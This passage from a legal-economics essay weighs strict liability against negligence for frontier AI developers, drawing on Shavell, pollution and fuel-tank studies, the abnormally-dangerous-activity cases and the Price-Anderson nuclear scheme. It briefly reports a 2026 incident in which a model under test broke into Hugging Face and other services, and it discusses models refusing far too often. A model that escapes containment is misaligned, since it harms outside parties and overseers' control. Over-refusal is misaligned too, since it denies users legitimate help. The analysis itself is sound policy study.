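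For a business, the effect works through prices. A strictly liable taxi firm has to charge enough to cover the pedestrians its careful drivers will still injure, so some passengers take the bus. Under negligence the fare leaves those injuries out, and people take too many taxis. The argument is weaker when the victims are the firm's own customers. Diners who know a restaurant's risk of food poisoning take it into account when deciding whether to eat there, so negligence works well enough for them, but strangers can't influence a firm's sales in this way. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) sees the main market failure in AI as this kind of risk to strangers, because developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while most of the risk falls on people who had no choice.

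This reasoning applies to common activities as well as unusual ones. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises courts for limiting strict liability to unusual ones.

### A release that should not happen

Suppose a developer could earn $7 million by releasing a model for a year. The release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in harm, an expected harm of $10 million. A precaution that costs $4 million would halve that chance. Since it would prevent $5 million of expected harm, a court applying Learned Hand's formula would require it.

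| Developer's choice | Expected harm | Developer's expected result under negligence | Developer's expected result under strict liability | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release without the precaution | $10 million | −$3 million | −$3 million | −$3 million |
| Release with the precaution | $5 million | +$3 million | −$2 million | −$2 million |

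Under negligence, the developer takes the precaution, releases the model and keeps $3 million. Because it has behaved reasonably by the court's standard, the remaining $5 million of expected harm falls on strangers, and society is $2 million worse off than if the model had stayed on the developer's servers. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose that $2 million itself, so it would not release the model.

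A court could in theory reach the same result under negligence by treating the release itself as careless. Holding the model back would have cost the developer $3 million and avoided $5 million of expected harm, so the release fails Hand's test. But the judge would then have to work out what the whole product was worth, not just what one filter cost. Shavell suggests that this kind of difficulty may be one reason courts define negligence by the level of care and don't consider the level of activity.

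The gap between the rules widens if nobody can tell after the disaster that the developer skipped the precaution. Under negligence, the developer then saves the $4 million, escapes liability and keeps the full $7 million, while society loses $3 million. Strict liability gives the same result as before because the court needs to observe only the harm. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks his mirror, which no court can establish. A developer makes many choices like this, such as how hard its engineers tried to get round a filter before approving it.

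Fast-changing technology makes the court's task even harder. Rizzo preferred strict liability because he thought tort law could not achieve efficiency in a world of uncertain technological change, according to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of his 1980 article. His argument also challenges Shavell's, because it rejects efficiency as the basis for choosing any liability rule.

So far the example assumes that victims recover everything they lose. The previous section gave several reasons why they might not, including the difficulty of proving causation and the rule against claims for purely economic loss. Suppose courts can see the precaution perfectly, but the developer expects to pay for only 60% of any harm it is responsible for. Under negligence, the developer would keep $1 million if it skipped the precaution ($7 million less $6 million in expected damages) and $3 million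 if it took the precaution, so it takes it. Under strict liability, the developer would still keep $1 million if it skipped the precaution, but nothing if it took it, because it would pay $4 million for the precaution and still expect to owe $3 million in damages. It therefore releases the model without the precaution, which is the worst outcome in the table.

This happens because taking the precaution removes all of the developer's expected liability under negligence but only half of it under strict liability. With these numbers, strict liability stops the release only if the developer expects to pay for more than 70% of the harm. The same arithmetic applies to a company whose assets would cover only part of the loss. At the widow's 17.5% odds, the developer would skip the precaution under either rule. A legislature that adopts strict liability but leaves the rules on causation and recoverable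 losses unchanged may gain little extra safety.

### Benefits the developer does not capture

The most serious objection to strict liability is that it makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, while the company receives only part of the benefit. In Shavell's model, the benefits go to the party that creates the risk or to its customers, and the $7 million in the example is only what the developer earns. Suppose the release also brought $4 million of benefits to people who paid nothing, perhaps because scientists used the model to find a treatment that anyone could copy. A careful release would then leave society $2 million better off. Under strict liability, the developer would still expect to lose $2 million and would hold the model back, so negligence would give the better result. In this example, any benefit to outsiders above $2 million would reverse the ranking of the two rules.

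For AI, those benefits could be very large. Competitors learn from each other's models, and discoveries made with a model spread well beyond the subscriber. Even paying customers may gain far more than they pay. A developer can capture some of that gain by charging more, but it can't capture every user's full gain with a single price.

One reply is that excusing developers from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy. It is worth most to the company whose model is expected to do the most harm, whether or not that model does any unusual good. A government could instead pay for the benefits directly. Weil recommends prizes and public subsidies for research on AI safety, which companies do too little of because rivals can use the results for free. A government could fund medical or scientific uses of AI in the same way. This reply is right in principle, but it assumes that the government can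 identify the benefits and will pay for them. If a government adopts strict liability without the subsidies, some worthwhile models will not be released.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reply differently, arguing that the burden of liability adjusts to the risk. Safety regulations impose their costs at once, even if the feared disaster was never likely. Under strict liability, a developer that is confident its model is safe should expect to pay very little, and people who disagree about the danger do not have to resolve that disagreement first. Weil and Arnold accept that fear of excessive litigation is reasonable in fields such as healthcare, where patients often suffer injuries even when doctors meet the standard of care. They are least worried about it for extreme harms, where the triggering event is rare and easy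 to recognise. A strict rule confined to catastrophes would not affect most ordinary uses of AI, though it could still deter the release of a general-purpose model that has both ordinary uses and a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

Weil and Arnold also compare liability to a carbon price, which makes emitters pay for the damage they do but lets them choose how to reduce it. The comparison is useful, but an emitter pays for every tonne, whereas the developer in the example would pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 even if it never took the precaution. An executive who expects to stay for five years has about a 0.5% chance of being in charge when the developer has to pay. Shavell's model assumes that a party treats a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $10 million every year, but real managers may not.

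Strict liability could also push development abroad. Weil acknowledges that foreign developers might have too few assets in the victims' country for courts there to enforce a judgment, and he suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's awards. He adds that liability cannot cover some harms. For example, if a company publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading companies then cut corners to stay ahead, no court will hold the first company responsible for the resulting harm.

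### Would victims take less care?

People who expect full compensation have less reason to avoid an accident. In the simplest version of Shavell's model, pedestrians who always receive compensation take no care. The usual remedy is the defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who was careless. Pedestrians then look before crossing, but they still walk too much, because they are fully compensated if they are hit despite being careful.

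Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the two sides' care and the harm done can lead both drivers and pedestrians to choose the right amount of driving and walking. For that, each side would have to bear the whole loss from accidents. The choice of rule therefore has to depend on whose activity it is more important to limit.

It is fairly clear that strict liability would not make potential victims of an AI-assisted attack on strangers less careful. The 200 victims could hardly have protected themselves by going out less, and people don't take less care to avoid death because a court might compensate their families. Cyberattacks are different because a hospital can patch its software and keep backups offline, and a strict rule that compensated it regardless would weaken its reasons to do so. Similarly, a firm on a flat-rate subscription might run a risky AI agent too freely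 if the developer had to cover the firm's own losses. Shavell observes that someone with full protection against injury from his power mower has no reason to mow the lawn less often.

Strict liability gives firms a reason to be careful, because careful firms have fewer accidents to pay for. Insurers overlooked this when they argued, in a 1987 government study quoted in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), that strict liability for pollution undermines the incentive to be careful, because careful firms have to pay as well. Other industry representatives said in the same study that liability had made companies more careful.

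### Evidence from other hazards

No frontier AI developer has yet faced strict liability for a catastrophe, so the evidence comes from older industries. Some of it suggests that companies respond to liability by moving the danger elsewhere.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied substances that make workers ill many years after exposure. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such illnesses was changing, and linked the changes in liability to substantial shifts in how quickly small corporations entered risky sectors. Their explanation is that large companies handed dangerous work to small ones with little to lose. In one case that fits this explanation, Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to a company run by two of its former employees.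 Regulators later fined that company $3.8 million for contamination, but by then it was worth $32.

The study measured where small firms appeared, not how many workers fell ill, so it cannot show that strict liability made anyone less safe. It also applies only partly to AI. A small firm cannot easily take over training a frontier model, which needs enormous computing power, but a large developer could license its model to a thinly funded start-up that runs the riskiest service.

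State pollution laws allow a more direct comparison of the two rules. The federal Superfund statute of 1980 makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up badly contaminated sites, and most states passed their own versions for less serious sites. The number of states using strict liability in these laws rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the rest relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin compared the number of people injured in chemical spills at plants and other fixed sites in each state over the same period.

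The paper's estimate of how strict liability affects injuries changed sign with the method. In a simple comparison that allowed for the amount of industry, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states with negligence. Allowing for fixed differences between states as well reduced the gap to about 40%. A further analysis modelled why states had chosen strict liability, and showed that those with many earlier spills and injuries were more likely to adopt it. After correcting for this, a strict liability state had about half as many injuries as a comparable negligence state.

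The last estimate is the most credible of the three because it accounts for the fact that states with dangerous industries pass tougher laws. But it depends heavily on how the study models states' decisions to adopt those laws. If legislatures act after an unusually bad year, injuries may fall afterwards even if the law has no effect. The study also measures only what state laws added to a federal regime that was already strict, so it may understate the effect of introducing strict liability where there was none.

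The results also depended on firm size. In strict liability states, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no measurable difference. In negligence states, a 1% increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, had found a similar pattern in the number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills, but not for the solvents they studied.

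This could mean that large firms became more careful, or that they passed their riskiest work to small ones. The share of plants that were small rose only from 67% to 70% over the nine years, which is evidence against a wave of new spin-offs. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* likewise concludes in its abstract that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number. The hopeful reading is that strict liability works best on firms with a lot to lose, which would include the handful of very large AI companies. However, the average state in the data had about 13 injuries a year across thousands of plants, so the study shows how firms manage frequent small accidents and is only weak evidence of how they would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster.

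Underground fuel tanks provide a cleaner experiment, though it tests something slightly different. From the late 1980s, federal rules required petrol stations to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered the cost for a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank per year. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 its station owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

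Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that compulsory insurance reduced releases from tanks after fines and safety rules had failed to. Small firms could escape fines through bankruptcy, and regulators had too few staff to check that every firm followed the rules. R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* reports that releases were about 65% of the number expected without the switch to insurance.

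A companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), gives a more cautious figure. It followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years. After the switch, the share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to its neighbours, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved roughly $400 million in cleanup costs. Insurance prices explain the change. One insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and up to $1,850 for an old single-walled one, so owners had a reason to replace or close the worst tanks early. Closing a tank is both an act of care and a reduction in activity, which is the response Shavell's model predicts when owners bear the full risk.

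Owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but this is unlikely according to the study, because concealment carried a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a station's soil before purchase. The results did not settle the political debate. Michigan once again had a state cleanup fund, which received $20 million a year from a fee on petroleum products, according to Reisner (2018), who ran the state's tank authority.

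The tank studies compare two ways of paying for leaks, not strict liability with negligence. They do support the underlying idea that owners take more care when their own costs rise with the risk they create. R Street Institute uses the results to argue against strict liability, saying that insurers avoided other kinds of pollution where the rules were harsh. Tank insurers could also use data from thousands of past leaks to set their prices, and insurers covering AI would have no such record.

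Offshore oil companies are closer in size to AI developers. A federal statute makes drillers strictly liable for spills, and a 1984 study by Opaluch and Grigalunas, cited by Alberini and Austin, found that companies' bids for drilling tracts reflected the environmental risks they perceived. These large firms took expected liability into account when deciding what a dangerous project was worth. However, oil companies could estimate their risk from earlier spills, while a frontier AI developer has to guess the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

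## Would courts treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity?

Congress made offshore drillers strictly liable by statute, but judges can also impose strict liability on their own by classing an activity as abnormally dangerous. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, urged them to do so for advanced AI, and in July 2026 he thought someone would eventually try the argument in court. Weil also wants judges to do this, but he accepts that they probably would not if they applied existing doctrine mechanically. The doctrine fits best when a model does physical damage on its own, and worst when a criminal uses the model.

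### From a burst reservoir to a two-part test

In 1860, contractors building a reservoir for an English mill owner, John Rylands, came across disused coal shafts and did not block them. The shafts led to Thomas Fletcher's mine. Soon after Rylands filled the reservoir, water burst through the shafts and did £937 of damage to the mine. The contractors had been careless, but Rylands had hired a competent engineer and had no way of knowing about the shafts. Fletcher still won, because the judges held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does, even if he was not at fault. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords agreed, but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

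Some American judges at first rejected *Rylands* because they feared it would hold back industry. The American Law Institute later built a broader test from the idea in its Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that courts often follow but do not have to. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) gives a judge six factors to weigh. In plain words, they are:

1. how likely the activity is to harm people, land or belongings;
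2. how serious the harm would probably be;
3. whether reasonable care can remove the risk;
4. how common the activity is;
5. whether it suits the place where the defendant carries it on;
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The institute replaced this list with a two-part test in section 20 of the Restatement (Third). The activity must be uncommon, and it must leave a significant risk even if everyone involved takes reasonable care (Simons, 2009, *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*). Section 20 also requires the risk to be foreseeable, "highly significant" and of physical harm. Under this test, the value of the activity no longer counts directly, so a developer could not escape strict liability by showing that its model is useful. State courts can choose either version, and many still use the six factors.

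Both versions favour common activities, partly for fairness. Drivers expose one another to roughly the same danger, so they have little reason to object to a rule that excuses careful driving. But someone who blasts rock beside houses exposes the neighbours to a danger they do not impose on him.

### Gasoline and acrylonitrile

Two cases about transporting dangerous chemicals show how differently judges can apply the six factors. Justice Hale's opinion for Washington's highest court in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972) concerns Carol House, a 17-year-old who died in a gasoline fire while driving home. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of gasoline had broken loose from its truck, crashed through a fence and landed on the road in front of her, and her car ignited the spill. The haulage company produced evidence that it serviced the trailer regularly and that even a very careful inspection would not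 have revealed the weakness in the metal. The jury found no negligence.

The court ruled for her family anyway and sent the case back for a jury to decide only the damages. It held that carrying gasoline in such quantities is abnormally dangerous because no amount of care protects the public from hidden defects or from other people's mistakes on the road. It also reasoned that a gasoline fire usually destroys the evidence that would show who was careless. A year earlier, the same court had refused to apply strict liability to a system of underground water mains, partly because the system had never broken before except in an earthquake.

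*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) reached the opposite result. In January 1979, a tank car at a rail yard near Chicago leaked 4,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical. About 3,000 residents had to leave their homes, and the railroad that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on the clean-up. It sued Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, but Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, reversed the decision.

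*Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) sets out Judge Posner's reasoning. Posner started from the third factor, whether care can remove the risk. If careful people can prevent an accident, negligence already gives them a reason to do so, and the law doesn't need a stricter rule. Strict liability is useful when care would not help but the defendant could move the activity, change it or do less of it. This is Shavell's distinction between care and activity level. Posner's model case was a balloonist who came down in a New York City vegetable garden in the early nineteenth century. No balloonist of the time could control where he landed, however careful he was, but he could have flown outside the city.

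Shipping acrylonitrile by rail did not meet Posner's test for strict liability. The leak resulted from someone's carelessness, not from the chemical corroding the tank, and a well-maintained car would almost never leak. Strict liability would not have led to safer routes either, because Chicago is a hub of the rail network and a detour could mean a longer journey on worse track. Posner distinguished *Siegler* because the gasoline fire in that case had destroyed the evidence, whereas the leaking tank car could still be inspected.

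Sykes thinks the result was sensible but criticises the Restatement factors behind it. He would have preferred the court to dismiss the strict liability claim because the railroad had accepted the risk by making a business of moving dangerous chemicals. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) argues that Posner's opinion has led other courts to avoid the doctrine even for businesses that impose high risks on outsiders. Posner was only predicting what Illinois courts would do, so no state court has to follow him. But most American law students read the opinion, and a developer's lawyers would cite it.

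### Is training a frontier model uncommon?

Ramakrishnan points out that under the Restatement (Third), a finding that AI is in common use would rule out strict liability altogether. That finding would depend on what counts as the activity. More than a billion people use AI, and asking a chatbot for a recipe is about as common as driving, but only a few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model. Training one is therefore uncommon, just as running a nuclear reactor is uncommon even though almost everyone uses electricity.

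The trial judge in *Indiana Harbor* drew a similar distinction. Cyanamid argued that shipping acrylonitrile was common because it happened almost daily. The judge replied that common usage depended on how many people took part, and very few shipped 20,000 gallons of it by tank car. Posner reversed the decision without relying on this point. Weil takes the same approach to AI, and considers training and deploying frontier models "clearly not activities of common usage", at least with current technology.

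Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more developers, including foreign ones, learn to build models with dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, an Anthropic co-founder predicted that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half. But if judges count developers rather than users, the number could be several times larger and still be small. Releasing a model is harder to classify than training one, because thousands of businesses put models into products, and a judge might not see how the developer's initial release differs from those later ones.

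### Does a serious risk remain despite reasonable care?

This is the harder requirement for plaintiffs. Weil believes that even with reasonable care, the risk of catastrophic misuse, or of a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, may remain "highly significant". *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a developer that uses the best available safeguards on a model that could help shut down a city's power grid. The safeguards may still fail because nobody yet knows how to make such a model reliably safe. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) likewise argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do.

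Their argument shows why care might fail, but a judge would also need some idea of how often it would. Take the release that still has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster after the developer has paid for the precaution. A judge who focused mainly on the size of the possible disaster could call that risk highly significant, while one who focused mainly on its probability might not. In practice, neither judge would know the probability. The Washington court knew from experience how gasoline behaves when thousands of gallons spill on a road, but a judge in an AI case would have to choose between experts' forecasts. The developer could also cite the water-main decision and argue that no model has ever caused such a disaster.

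Evidence of negligence could weaken a victim's claim for strict liability. In the widow's case, the best proof of negligence is that nobody read the two flags on the attacker's account. But if reading them would have prevented the attack, reasonable care could have removed at least that part of the risk, and the developer could argue, as Posner did about the tank car, that negligence liability is adequate. The widow could make both claims in the alternative, but the more obvious the missed precaution is, the less she needs strict liability and the harder it is to get.

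Reasonable care must mean care in carrying on the activity, not the choice to forgo it. Otherwise even blasting would not count as abnormally dangerous, because a quarry owner can avoid every accident by never blasting. A developer therefore cannot show that care always removes the risk by arguing that it could keep the model on its own servers until safeguards improve. Weil expects courts to define care just as narrowly when they judge AI releases in negligence cases. This is the strongest reason for applying strict liability, because negligence liability would not stop a developer from carefully releasing a model that should not have been released at all.

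### When a criminal supplies the danger

The widow would also struggle to show that the risk remains even when all actors take reasonable care, as the Restatement (Third) requires, because a man planning to kill 200 people is not taking reasonable care. On a literal reading, the test excludes most of the danger from deliberate misuse, although Weil includes misuse in his estimate of the risk.

Decisions about guns support the literal reading. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity, not the result of improper use. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to their users. Posner also doubted that Cyanamid was the right defendant, because it had shipped the chemical and a railroad had carried it. Even in *Siegler*, a concurring judge would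 have excused the haulage company if another driver had carelessly hit its truck. A developer that runs its model on its own servers is more closely involved than any of these sellers, but the widow would still be asking the court to extend the doctrine.

Ramakrishnan's examples show why a judge might hesitate to impose strict liability. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and empties it. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft because its model taught programming well.

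Advocates could reply by limiting the strict rule to models with abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that attacks a power grid on its own might qualify, but he asks how a judge should treat one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Those abilities also help defenders, and he thinks any sensible line would depend on the same weighing of risks and benefits that courts already use in negligence cases. But courts have drawn rough lines of this kind before. In *Siegler*, gasoline was abnormally dangerous in a tanker but not in a car's fuel tank. A similar line for AI would be harder to draw, because a model's ability to cause a pandemic is harder to measure than a volume of gasoline.

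A model that escapes during testing fits the doctrine better, because no criminal comes between the developer and the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that a model it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of the month it had disclosed breaches of several other services. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The facts resemble *Rylands*, in which a man brought something onto his land for his own purposes and it escaped.

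The incident is a weaker example of an ultrahazardous activity than Porcaro suggests. He calls it a perfect one, but he also says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which would support an ordinary negligence claim. The known losses were answers to a benchmark test, not injuries or damaged property. If a carefully contained model escaped and disabled the controls at a chemical plant, the victims would have a much stronger case for strict liability.

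### Which harms would the strict rule cover?

If a court classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, developers would be strictly liable only for the kind of harm that made it so dangerous. For example, a pedestrian who trips over a hose outside a chlorine plant cannot rely on strict liability, because tripping is not the kind of harm that makes the plant abnormally dangerous. The court's reasons for the classification would therefore determine which harms were covered. If it relied on the danger that a model might help create a pathogen, victims of a resulting epidemic could claim under strict liability, but a patient whose doctor followed a plausible but wrong diagnosis from the same model could not.

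This limit partly answers another objection, that most uses of AI are harmless or valuable. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm himself, it might make the model refuse far too often. General government subsidies for AI would not help, because the developer would still save money with each refusal. Strict liability confined to catastrophic dangers would leave the medicine question under negligence. Excessive refusals would remain a problem in biology and computer security, where the same answer can help a researcher or an attacker.

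The strict rule would also exclude many financial losses. Porcaro accepts that courts would have to stretch the rule to cover data theft, and thinks they are most likely to do so when a cyberattack causes physical harm. A hospital whose equipment failed during an attack would have a better claim than a bank that lost a day's business.

Customers may not be able to use the strict rule. Simons notes that under the Restatement (Third) it does not protect people who approach the dangerous activity for some benefit, such as a visitor who goes up to a keeper's tiger for a photograph. A court could apply this exception to a subscriber who used a model for advice and suffered harm. The parents in *Raine* would then gain little from the doctrine, because their son was a user. The exception would not cover strangers such as the widow's husband.

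### Are models like employees or tigers?

Employers are liable for torts their employees commit on the job, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Some scholars would extend this rule to AI agents, making the developer or user liable whenever an agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it.

Ramakrishnan thinks this can work when an agent does something like hiring a hitman, which is plainly an intentional wrong. He finds it much harder to say when a model has been negligent, since it may produce a diagnosis without reasoning anyone can follow. Comparing its error rate with that of competent doctors works only until most of them use the same model. The model is then measured against its own error rate, so it can never fall below the standard.

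The analogy also fails once the model leaves the company. A charity that trains a young man for work is not liable if he later injures somebody while working for someone else, and a developer could argue that it is likewise not liable for a model that a stranger has downloaded. The rule also does not always reward the safest choice. Suppose a developer can either train its model to refuse suspicious requests or check users' identities before giving them access to a dangerous capability. If the developer pays only when the model itself behaves unreasonably, it has a reason to choose the training even if identity checks would prevent more attacks.

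Weil compares frontier AI with a neighbour's pet tiger, whose keeper must pay for a bite however strong the cage was. Like a tiger, a model can act in ways that its keeper did not choose and could not predict. But the animal rule applies to owners and possessors, and someone who downloads a model and runs it at home looks more like a keeper than the developer does. The analogy is also weak when the model only gives advice and a human carries out the attack.

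Dogs may be a closer comparison for most models. Dogs are common and usually harmless, so an owner is strictly liable only if he knows that his particular dog is abnormally dangerous. A similar rule for AI would make a developer strictly liable only if it knew that its particular model was abnormally dangerous, rather than imposing strict liability for frontier AI as a whole.

### What a judge could do without a statute

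In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that a judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The judge would assess each company in the supply chain separately, so training a model might qualify as abnormally dangerous even if adapting it for a hospital did not. A state's highest court could adopt the rule for that state in a single case, as Washington's did for gasoline. It could also reject the literal reading of "all actors" and count foreseeable misuse as part of the risk.

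But courts have to wait for a suitable case, and until one of them adopts the rule, developers will discount it. If the widow's lawyers see a 10% chance that a court will adopt strict liability, which is probably too high for a misuse case, her chance of winning rises only from 10.5% to 11.2%. The developer's expected liability for the $2 billion loss rises from $210 million to $224 million. An increase that small would rarely change whether a developer releases a model.

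A legislature could give developers notice before they train the next model. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, it could also ignore the doctrinal obstacles. It could set a threshold in computing power, cover financial losses and harm caused by criminals, and keep the strict rule in force however many companies enter the business. One model bill would declare AI development abnormally dangerous. Weil's proposal for punitive damages based on catastrophes that nearly happened would probably need a statute too, because a strictly liable developer may have done nothing bad enough to warrant punitive damages under current law.

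## How does nuclear law handle disasters larger than a company?

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets liability rules for nuclear power, an industry whose worst accident could cost more than any company in it could pay. The Act makes the owners of nuclear reactors buy insurance, share the cost of one another's accidents, and compensate victims of the most serious accidents without contesting fault. In return, it caps what the industry can owe. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065. No American legislature has passed anything similar for AI, though some scholars have proposed it.

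The U.S. Supreme Court described the origins of the Price-Anderson Act in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Congress first planned nuclear power as a government monopoly and opened it to private companies in 1954. The companies thought a major accident was very unlikely but could not rule one out, and they told Congress they would withdraw unless it limited their liability. Insurers offered only about $60 million of cover. In March 1957, government scientists estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage to property. The original Act added $500 million of government money to the insurance and capped total liability at the resulting $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage.

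### Where the money comes from

If a reactor in Ohio leaked and caused $10 billion of damage to the public, private insurance would pay first. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, every site must carry $500 million of cover, which cost an average of about $1.5 million a year in 2025. One pool of insurers provides all of this cover. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, the limit applies to the whole life of the policy, not to each accident.

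The owners of all large reactors then divide the remaining $9.5 billion equally. The scheme covers 95 reactors, so they would owe $100 million for each one. The Ohio company would pay no more per reactor than a careful company in Arizona. These payments are called retrospective premiums, because the owners pay them only after an accident. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code, limit them to $158.026 million per reactor, which gives the total:

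95 × $158.026 million + $500 million = $15.5 billion

A 5% surcharge on the retrospective premiums can raise this to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing above that sum. The Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary, but names no source of money and does not guarantee full compensation.

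Victims might also wait years for payment, because an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor each year for any one accident. At that rate, the Ohio claims would take more than four years to fund and the full second layer more than six. In 1988 the U.S. Congress directed that if a year's premiums do not cover that year's claims, the Commission must ask Congress for an advance or borrow within limits that Congress approves. If an owner refuses to pay its share, the Commission can pay instead, take a lien on the owner's property and suspend its licence. Victims therefore do not depend on the solvency of the company that had the accident, which solves much of the judgment-proof problem up to the cap.

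The government's share of compensation for a nuclear disaster has shrunk as the industry has grown. In 1957 the government would have paid $500 million of the $560 million liability cap. By 1978, when 63 reactors were contributing, it would have paid $105 million. For large reactors, the industry now funds everything up to the cap.

A size threshold can leave a gap if it applies to each reactor instead of the whole plant. Reactors below 100 megawatts stay out of the shared layer, and NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The plant would produce up to 462 megawatts, but the Congressional Research Service calculates that a single insurance policy of up to $74 million could cover it. A law that defined frontier AI by the computing power of each model could leave the same gap for a company that ran several models just below the threshold.

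### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

In 1966, Congress wanted strict liability for serious nuclear accidents in every state, but it did not want to replace state tort law with a federal rule. Under the method it chose instead, reactor owners and their insurers agree by contract to give up certain defences if the Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

Under the statute the U.S. Congress passed that year, a defendant can no longer argue that it was not at fault, that the victim was careless, or that it is immune as a charity or public body. Nor can it argue, within limits set by the statute, that the victim sued too late. Victims must still prove their injury, its cause and the amount of their loss. This is strict liability in effect, though not in name, and it is harsher than the usual kind because the victim's own carelessness is no defence.

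The Commission must make two findings before it can declare such an occurrence. One is that a substantial amount of radiation escaped, for example enough to give someone outside the site a whole-body dose of more than 20 rems, four times the annual limit for a nuclear worker. The other is that the accident caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage. Any of these is enough:

- five people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of injury;
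- one person loses at least $2.5 million, or everyone together loses at least $5 million;
- at least 50 people lose $5,000 or more each, and the total is at least $1 million.

These dollar figures have not changed since 1968, so inflation has lowered the damage threshold in real terms. But no accident has passed both tests, not even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After that accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. By 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Ordinary tort law would probably have excluded some of those losses, such as wages lost by people whose own property was unharmed.

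The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Whether the Accident at the Three Mile Island* concluded in 1980 that the accident was not extraordinary because too little radiation had escaped, even though the losses were far above $5 million. The Commission later proposed new criteria, partly because it had found the old ones hard to apply. It withdrew the proposal in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), reasoning that the Act requires both a substantial release and substantial damage. Public Citizen, the campaign group behind the original petition, protested in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* that some people who had lived near the plant now had cancer.

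A different decision might not have helped those people. About 2,000 residents sued over illnesses, and the ten whose cases the courts used as tests lost because they could not prove that they had received enough radiation. They would have had to prove this even with the waivers.

The classification matters more in accidents where fault is the main dispute. For accidents below the top tier, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question require victims to prove that the operator broke federal limits on radiation doses. An operator that stayed within those limits is not liable, even if a jury might have thought it careless. In 2025 one appeals court disagreed and let Missouri residents who blame their cancers on radioactive waste rely on state standards of care. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* reports that the Supreme Court declined to review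 that decision in May 2026. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) advises operators that their risk of liability now depends on where victims sue.

Under the majority rule, a victim just below the severity threshold has a harder case than in an ordinary negligence suit, while a victim just above it has a much easier one. An AI statute with a severity tier could avoid making cases below the threshold harder by leaving negligence law in place there.

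### Two kinds of channelling

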